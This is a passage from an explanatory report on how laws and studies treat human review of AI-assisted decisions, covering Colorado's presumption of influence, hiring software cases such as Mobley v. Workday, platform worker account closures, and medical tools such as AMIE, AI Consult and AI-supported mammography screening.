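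The draft did not require reviewers to reread everything each time. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff. But if the customer's circumstances are unusual or the system lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to consider new evidence. The second case would cover a borrower like Ruth Adeyemi.

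### Who has to prove influence

It is hard to prove that a score affected a particular decision, because the person who made the decision may not know. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about an applicant, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the result unless the company shows otherwise.

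To rebut the presumption, an employer can offer evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

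In its August proposal, the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law set out two standards and asked the public which to adopt. Under the first, an output would fall outside the law only if its effect was trivial, and one way to rebut the presumption was to show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output was available. Under the second, an output would fall outside the law if it was not a substantial factor, and the evidence would concern the reviewer's analysis, authority and understanding. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, judged the second standard easier for companies to satisfy. The evidence Staney quotes from the adopted rules closely resembles the evidence under the second standard, but also includes time.

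The first standard would have given companies a specific legal reason to adopt judgement-first design. That reason holds only if the final decision matches the first one. When a recruiter records "interview", sees a low score and changes the entry to "reject", the record is strong evidence that the score influenced the outcome. Companies might therefore hesitate to keep such records. A presumption of influence reduces that worry, because it would apply to a company without records anyway. Without that presumption, the records could hurt a company that would otherwise have faced no evidence.

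The adopted list has a different weakness, because time, authority, expertise and other information make independent judgement possible but do not show that it took place. The specialists in Anthropic's experiment had expertise, the underlying data and the final say, yet the AI agent strongly influenced their choices of method. An employer with staff like them could probably offer everything on Colorado's list. Withholding the score from a random sample of applications and comparing the outcomes would be a more direct test. An employer could offer such a comparison as evidence, but the quoted rules do not call for one.

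### Whether Colorado can enforce the law

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final on 3 December. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation.

A court order may delay enforcement further. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 act, and in April 2026 it joined the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days after the final adoption of rules to request an injunction that would block the law. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, that period ends on 17 December. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state cannot investigate or penalise alleged violations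 that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request.

The legislature replaced the 2024 act in May, after the court issued its order. The order ties xAI's deadline to rules under the 2024 act or any law that replaces it, and Staney treats the pause in enforcement as covering the new act too. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the ban on investigations as applying to the 2024 act, so the ban is less certain than the deadline to cover the new act. Either way, the order restrains the state but does not release companies from their duties.

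### One hiring score in four places

Suppose the employer in the earlier example, which has 1,000 applicants and a recruiter who reads only the top 50, bought its scoring software from a supplier. The software ranks one applicant 400th, and nobody opens her application. It ranks another 30th, and the recruiter sees his score, reads his application for ten minutes and turns him down. The software uses no sensitive data, and the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply.

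| Law | Ranked 400th, application unread | Ranked 30th, application read |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Banned unless an exception applies | Outside the ban, unless the recruiter drew strongly on the score |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk system, so oversight duties apply | The same |
| United Kingdom | Allowed with safeguards | No Article 22C safeguards if the recruiter's part was meaningful |
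| California, from January 2027 | Covered, with notice and access, and perhaps an opt-out or appeal | Not covered if the recruiter met the three conditions |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered, with an explanation, correction and possibly a human review | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |

All four places regulate the rejection of the woman ranked 400th, even if the employer describes the software as a tool that advises a recruiter. They differ mostly in the consequences. In the EU, the employer needs an exception, and consent is a doubtful one when an applicant might lose the job by refusing it. Regulators' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but one person could read 1,000 applications in less than a week. The SCHUFA judgment may also make the supplier responsible for an automated decision.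 That case concerned credit, but the Court interpreted general words that apply equally to hiring.

In the UK, the employer can keep using the ranking if it informs the woman and lets her contest the result with a human. In California, it has to give her notice and access, but may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software assesses only her ability to do the job and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. In Colorado, she should receive an explanation within 30 days.

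The tests differ more clearly in the case of the man ranked 30th. Most of them depend on what the recruiter did during those ten minutes. In California, the rules don't cover his case if the recruiter read his application properly, and he may never learn about the score. In Colorado, the employer must also be able to prove that the recruiter did so, so an employer that keeps no records should treat him as covered. The AI Act applies to the software whether or not the recruiter read his application.

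Some of these results would change with a different design. If the recruiter never saw the scores of the 50 applicants, there would be little basis for applying Colorado's presumption to them, but hiding the scores would not help with the other 950, whose scores had already excluded them. If the software only put each CV into a standard format, it would probably fall outside all the rules on automated decisions, but the employer would again have 1,000 applications to read.

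### Where to set the threshold

Business groups think Colorado's threshold is too low. CCIA argues that covering any more than trivial output goes well beyond California's test and could disrupt routine business. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that the presumption in the August draft applied to most screening tools in applicant tracking systems, as well as software that ranks résumés or scores interviews. Many employers use such tools alongside careful human review, and they would have to document that review or send notices. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no estimate of the cost, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties begin.

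The time compliance takes depends mainly on how many applicants ask for a human review. Explaining 950 rejections takes little time if the employer can generate the letters from its records. If a tenth of those applicants asked for a review and each took 15 minutes, the employer would spend almost 24 hours on reviews, compared with about 33 hours to read all 1,000 applications for two minutes each. For some employers, the law would remove much of the time saving that led them to buy the software. Whether that is a flaw in the law depends on whether the software saved time by skipping work the employer owed applicants.

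Too many notices could also make each one less useful. If almost every employer uses some kind of score, applicants will receive the same paragraph after every rejection and may stop reading it, as clinicians do with alerts. A notice that included the score and how the employer used it would be harder to ignore.

Consumer groups want more protection, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two others in urging Colorado to strengthen its rules. The main danger of a high threshold is that companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed it, and nobody outside can see how they decided. Since 2023, for example, New York City's law on hiring software has required employers to publish bias audits, but only for tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score that an employer weighs alongside other criteria counts only if it carries more weight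 than any other criterion. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from 18. Some of the others may have used no such software, some may have broken the law, and some may have concluded that their recruiters had enough discretion for the law not to apply. Neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell these groups apart from outside.

A low threshold for applying the law is easier to defend when the consequences are mild. Colorado requires covered companies to provide explanations, corrections and some reviews, but lets them keep using their software. If it banned the covered uses, as the GDPR does with solely automated decisions, a presumption triggered by a glance at a score would be far too harsh. The GDPR's narrower trigger makes more sense with a ban, but it gives people weaker protection when a reviewer is present and has little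 effect on the decision.

California could keep its high threshold and still give companies less reason to rely on nominal review. Its second condition requires the reviewer to analyse the output and other relevant information, and a regulator could ask companies to prove that reviewers do this. A company might show that its reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors. A company whose reviewers caught only three would find it hard to argue that the reviewers, rather than the software, were making the decisions.

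## Hiring and managing workers

An employer may review AI recommendations carefully at one stage of hiring and let software decide at another. Each person gets less attention at stages where the employer has more people to consider.

| Stage | What current systems do | Who usually settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Choose who sees an advert, search for candidates, draft messages | Software, for people who never hear of the job |
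| Screening | Check requirements, filter and set aside applications | Often software |
| Ranking | Score applicants by predicted fit | A recruiter near the top of the list, software below |
| Interview | Write questions, conduct interviews, summarise or rate answers | A recruiter |
| Offer | Check backgrounds, suggest pay | A hiring manager |
| Management | Assign tasks and shifts, monitor and rate work | Software for many assignments, a manager for promotion |
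| Dismissal | Flag fraud or low output, suspend accounts | A manager in most jobs, software on some platforms |

Software can exclude people before they apply by not showing them a job advert, and reviewing applications later can't help them. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues paid Facebook to show job adverts, choosing the same broad target audience for each. Facebook's software showed adverts for lumber jobs to a group that was about 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers to one that was about 85% female, although the researchers had not asked it to favour either sex.

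*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes interview-stage systems that write questions, run practice interviews and summarise transcripts. It warns that a fluent AI interviewer may still ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. But an employer at this stage is choosing among a few people and can usually meet them.

### Why advice becomes a decision at screening

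Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, describe an opening for a junior software developer that drew 34,493 applicants for 70 places on the shortlists. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each application would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read them all.

Few employers will pay for that much reading, so recruiters need some way to choose which applications to open, and the software's score is already on the screen. Because employers can usually fill the job with someone else, they also have little reason to look for strong applicants the software set aside.

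A score may also distinguish applicants less well than it appears to. In four openings that Aka and colleagues studied, no applicant's keyword-based résumé score exceeded 96.5 out of 100, and those whom recruiters shortlisted from résumés averaged 92. Applicants can raise such a score by listing the right skills. Among people who took an AI interview for the developer job, 21% had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings.

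An employer can't tell from the pass rate whether a new version of its screening software treats applicants as the old one did. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single judgement by a language model with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the candidate and one for the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications but differed in which ones they selected, and some selections changed when the researchers ran the same method again. The résumés were artificial, and the experiment does not show which method chose better people.

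### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Under the division-of-work pattern, software gathers information and a person judges it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested something close to this on real applicants in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It used the recruiters' interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language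 and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The recruiters do not seem to have made more offers simply by lowering their standards, since about 56% of offers after AI interviews led to at least a month's work, compared with 53% after human interviews. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted a higher offer rate.

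The AI's interviews covered a median of nine topics, and the recruiters' covered five. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended about 7% this way. Recruiters may start deciding during the interview and stop asking questions once the answer seems clear, which an interviewer with no power to decide has less reason to do. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but if correct, it would be a reason to separate interviewing from deciding.

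The two groups differed in more than who conducted the interview. Recruiters judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's interviews in the other, and they may have been more generous to interviews they had not taken part in. They scored the AI interviews slightly higher but relied less on those scores and more on the language test, so they did not simply accept whatever the AI had gathered.

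Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, offers took longer with the AI than with a recruiter. The median time from first interview contact to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter, because recruiters took longer to review the AI's interviews. The AI also broke down in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to it. Of the applicants who chose between the AI and a recruiter, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it could interview them immediately. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. After the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

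The results support using software to gather information that a person then examines. But the process also used an algorithm to decide which remote applicants could go on to an interview. It scored them on how much detail they gave in a short online form, and the firm screened out those below a cut-off. The experiment began after this screening, so it cannot show how many good applicants the cut-off removed.

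### When the interview becomes a filter

Aka and colleagues tested an AI system that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, then rates each skill and gives an overall score. Recruiters can open the video and transcript but typically don't, so they rely on the AI's assessment of the conversation. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that owns the system.

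In one experiment, 1,108 people completed an AI interview for four technical jobs. Some recruiters chose shortlists from résumés and résumé scores alone, while others also saw the AI's reports. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen without them. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the 17.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points.

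The other experiment used the developer opening, which had 34,493 applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 to a process that began with the AI interview and the rest to ordinary résumé screening. Of the 35 people shortlisted from the AI group, 54% passed the final interview, compared with 34% of the 35 shortlisted from the résumé group. With so few people, a difference that large could be due to chance.

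Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview finished it. Recruiters were free to shortlist any of the other 19,133, but they had so many applications that they considered only people who had finished. A step meant to give recruiters more information about applicants therefore ended the process for three quarters of those invited. The applicants' experience, education, age, sex and résumé scores explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

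The process also moved work from the employer to the applicants. If the interviews averaged 35 minutes, the people who completed them spent about 3,700 hours in total competing for 35 places on a shortlist.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on a similar requirement. Aka and colleagues report that about 3,000 people applied for technical jobs in the United States, and that having to record answers for an AI to assess cut the share who continued by about 53%. The effect was strongest among women and the best-qualified applicants. Most applicants in the Philippines accepted an AI interviewer, but their interview was short and could lead quickly to a job offer, so applicants for other jobs may not react the same way.

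### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the hiring software supplier Workday. He alleges that its screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Workday argued that it was not an employer and that the discrimination laws he relied on did not cover it.

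In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed because those laws also cover an employer's agents. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which they used to do themselves. Lin distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. She noted that one rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had considered him. She wrote that exempting software from the law could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally. Lin ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

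In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a group claim against Workday for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a judge ruled that claims under California law could go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, in two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability, and asked the court to break up the age group. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

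Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions". It says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match, and bring up past applicants. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. According to Workday, applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

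That comparison is weak evidence about how much the software influenced decisions in practice. Employers that switched a feature on may have differed from the others in many ways, and most applicants for any job are rejected with or without software. The stronger argument is that the court would have to examine each job separately. A careful recruiter can treat the software's output as advice while a hurried one simply follows it, so it is hard to prove in a single case that the software decided millions of people's applications. The data the plaintiffs obtained also do not include applicants' ages. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore depends on records that the employer and supplier may never have kept.

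### The Eightfold lawsuit

The suit against Eightfold over its scores of 0 to 5 avoids some of these difficulties because the plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, need not show that the software discriminated. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law regulating companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. If the law applies, job applicants must be told about a report and given a chance to correct it.

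The plaintiffs sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collects data from sources including social media profiles. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert".

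Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argues that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. The court's decision could matter well beyond Eightfold. The Act covers reports that employers use in considering someone for a job, even if a person makes the final choice. If the Act applies, an applicant would have the right to see and correct the report even when a recruiter reviews it carefully. That right would help someone whose score rests on a wrong job title or another person's profile, but would do less for someone whom the software misjudges from accurate data.

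### Managing and dismissing workers

Once people are hired, software may assign, monitor and rate their work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls this algorithmic management and surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about it, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). In results published in 2025, 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan.

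Managers seldom approve each delivery or taxi ride, and requiring them to would do little good, since a bad assignment may cost a driver a few pounds. The case for a human decision is much stronger when a driver could lose their account, because that ends their income.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated such alerts and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

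Two people had signed off on each closure, but the Court of Appeal found their involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its employees contributed to the decisions or what qualifications they had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR and ordered Uber to explain them. In October 2023 another court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

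The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Its rules on software cover self-employed people as well as employees. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also employ enough people to oversee its software, give them the authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection addresses a problem seen in Poland's employment service, where managers discouraged advisers from overriding the system.

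The directive could still lead to review in name only, because a person who clicks "close account" without reading anything has literally made the decision. Courts could prevent that by asking the same questions as the Amsterdam court, including what the reviewer knew and whether anyone heard the driver's side.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline, and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and in most member states they generally cannot yet enforce the new rules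 against a private company.

The directive also doesn't cover ordinary employers that use similar tools to manage staff. In 2019 the news site The Verge published a letter in which an Amazon lawyer said its warehouse system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the system, but it is still a deciding system.

### A screening design for 1,000 applicants

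Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants and ten interview places wants to use software without leaving 950 people to a ranking. It could organise the work as follows:

1. The software puts every application into the same layout, hides names and photographs, links each fact to its source page and asks applicants for missing documents.
2. It sorts the applications by fit several times and selects 150, including those whose position changes most between runs. It cannot send a rejection.
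3. It adds 100 applications drawn at random from the other 850 and shuffles all 250 together. The recruiter sees no scores and cannot tell which applications came from the random sample.
4. The recruiter reads each application and records "worth interviewing" or "reject", with a short reason. The software locks each entry.
5. After the last entry, the software reveals the scores. A second recruiter, who has seen neither the scores nor the first recruiter's answers, reads the cases with the largest disagreements.
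6. The employer tells the 750 unread applicants how the software sorted them, and anyone who asks gets a reading before the employer fills the interview places.

Showing the scores only at the end keeps the recruiter from learning to predict them. Any AI interview at this stage should be optional, and the recruiter should not see who declined it. The employer should also compare selection rates by race and sex across many jobs, because the bias in the University of Washington experiment could not be seen in any single application.

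| Work | Recruiter time |
|---|---|
| Reading 250 applications for 2 minutes each | 8 h 20 min |
| Second reading of 40 disagreements for 5 minutes each | 3 h 20 min |
| Reading 250 more applications on request for 2 minutes each | 8 h 20 min |
| Total | 20 h |

The numbers of disagreements and requests are assumptions. If all 750 unread applicants asked for a reading, the design would take 36 hours and 40 minutes, slightly more than the roughly 33 hours needed to read everyone from the start.

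The random sample shows whether the sorting works. If the recruiter finds nobody worth interviewing among the 100, about 3% of the 850, or roughly 25 people, could still be worth interviewing. If the recruiter finds four, the best estimate is 34 people, more than three times the number of interview places, and the employer should read the remaining applications. Before anyone sees the results, the employer should decide how many finds in the sample would lead it to read the rest.

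With 250 requests, the software would still decide the outcome for 500 people. In the EU, the employer would need an exception to the GDPR's ban on such decisions, so it would probably do better to spend another 13 hours reading every application. With 10,000 applicants, reading every application would take 333 hours, while this design would take about 120 hours if a third of the unread applicants asked for a reading. A sample of 100 with no errors would be much less reassuring with that many applicants, because it could miss an error rate of 3%, which would mean nearly 300 overlooked people.

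## Diagnosis and treatment

A hospital is more likely than an employer to discover its mistakes. Employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, but a patient with a missed disease may come back sicker, and a biopsy can show that a diagnosis based on a scan was wrong. Researchers can therefore compare a medical AI's answers with what later turned out to be true, although they will miss patients who recover without treatment or go to another hospital.

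Clinical decisions are also harder to postpone, because delay can do as much harm as error. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) examines the diagnosis of collapsed lungs. A collapsed lung may appear on an X-ray only as a line a millimetre wide, and it can become life-threatening after the patient goes home. A CT scan is reliable, but it takes time and exposes the patient to radiation, so doctors cannot order one for everyone with chest pain. At night in a Turkish emergency department, a general practitioner or a trainee may have to decide alone.

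In one experiment, 231 emergency physicians in Turkey read 20 X-rays, first without an AI's markings and then with them. For the subtle collapses, physicians initially answered "no" 339 times, and in 211 of those cases they chose to order a CT scan after seeing the AI's alert. Every AI answer was correct, so the experiment cannot show how many needless scans a less accurate system would cause. But it does illustrate an advantage doctors have, which is that they can often settle a disagreement with the software by ordering a further test instead of choosing between the two answers.

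### The doctor's duty

A licensed doctor owes each patient a standard of care and can be sued for falling short of it. AI complicates this duty because it can leave a record that the doctor was warned. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors two cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious on a CT scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when an AI had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time over a brain bleed and 78.7% over a lung cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50.0% and 63.5%.

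When a radiologist is sued for ignoring an AI alert that proved correct, jurors see that alert but not the false alarms the radiologist rightly ignored. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital that wants its doctors to feel free to disagree with the AI could therefore record how often each kind of alert is wrong. Otherwise doctors may order scans mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which Bernstein fears will raise costs and worry patients. The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

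### When decision support becomes a medical device

In the United States, the FDA can require evidence that a medical device is safe and effective before a company sells it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, it must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
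2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance revised on 6 January and again on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the four legal criteria for decision support software that is not regulated as a medical device. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. For this criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. It also recommends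 that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the individual patient's data.

The revision made two main changes. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could previously offer only a list of treatments. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also changed its reason for regulating software used in urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that such software used to fail the third criterion and now fails the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

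Small differences in use can therefore change how the FDA treats a product:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Finds the abnormalities in the image itself |
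| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury |

The stricter treatment of urgent software makes sense. If nobody has time to check a recommendation, patients depend on the software's accuracy, so someone should test its accuracy before the software goes on sale. The tolerance for single recommendations is more questionable. A doctor may see only one diagnosis because the software has ruled out the others as highly improbable, and the doctor ought to check that judgement.

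The fourth criterion requires that software let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but they might not do so. The FDA considers how urgent the medical problem is but not how busy the doctor is, so software for chronic back pain can qualify even if a clinic gives its doctors four minutes per patient. When the software uses a language model, a doctor can check the facts in its explanation against the patient's record, but the explanation may not show how the model reached its answer. Covington notes that developers of complex algorithms may struggle to make them both transparent and easy to use.

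### An AI that interviews the patient

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that is not allowed to give patients individual diagnoses or treatment advice. It asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses, and asks more questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A separate AI agent checks each message for individual advice before the patient sees it.

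After the interview, AMIE writes a note with the patient's account, any measured findings, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews these alongside the full transcript and can edit any part of the note. The physician then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. Because the interview is already over, the physician can review cases whenever time allows.

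A randomised test with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios compared AMIE with early-career physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All of them had to interview patients without giving any advice, and experienced physicians reviewed their work. AMIE did better at interviewing, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the decisions made after reviewing its work were better too. However, doctors do not normally work under this restriction, and the researchers accept that the test probably underestimates clinicians. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to working this way.

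AMIE interviews the patient and gives the physician a finished assessment and a message ready to send, so the physician's role in the diagnosis is to review it and sign off. In the test, one of AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A physician busy correcting a fluent draft could easily miss such an omission. A judgement-first version would show only the transcript and findings until the physician entered a diagnosis.

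AMIE has since interviewed real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who used it before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. No conversation needed stopping, but by the rule used earlier for error-free records, up to about 3% of similar conversations still could.

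The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between its diagnoses and the doctors', or between their treatment plans in safety and appropriateness. But they rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

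The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patients. They had also received AMIE's summary and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. The study had no comparison group and excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Having a physician watch every interview is a sensible precaution in research, but a clinic that did this would save little of its doctors' time. Reviewing cases afterwards is more practical, if the software reliably withholds advice until then.

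### An AI that checks the clinician's work

Penda Health's AI Consult, the Nairobi tool described earlier, checks the clinician's work and interrupts only for serious problems. Penda had built decision trees into its records system before, but Korom and colleagues explain that fixed rules could not cover the variety of problems its clinicians saw each day.

A 2025 study compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where some clinicians had the AI Consult tool and others did not. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that using it at every Penda clinic would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. Penda had to coach its clinicians and track their responses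 to alerts, so installing the software alone might have achieved less.

The physicians who rated the visits worked from written records. An alert that prompts a clinician to write down a missing detail improves the record even if it doesn't change the patient's treatment. The 2026 trial described earlier followed the patients themselves and found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

The two results are compatible. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so preventing an error often makes no visible difference. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients and the tool prevents a tenth of those failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, a trial would need roughly

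*16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.004² ≈ 38,000*

patients in each group. The evidence is therefore good that AI Consult reduces errors in the record, but it does not yet establish that patients recover more often. A clinic might reasonably use the tool anyway if it is cheap and its alerts are usually right, since the clinician can reject a bad one.

### An AI that decides how many people read a scan

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. As Lund University explains, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who decided whether to call a woman back for further tests. The software therefore decided how many radiologists read each scan but only advised them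 on the diagnosis.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) examines *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best available measure of what screening missed, although some develop only after the scan.

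| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. With so few cases it could be due to chance, and the true effect could lie anywhere between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

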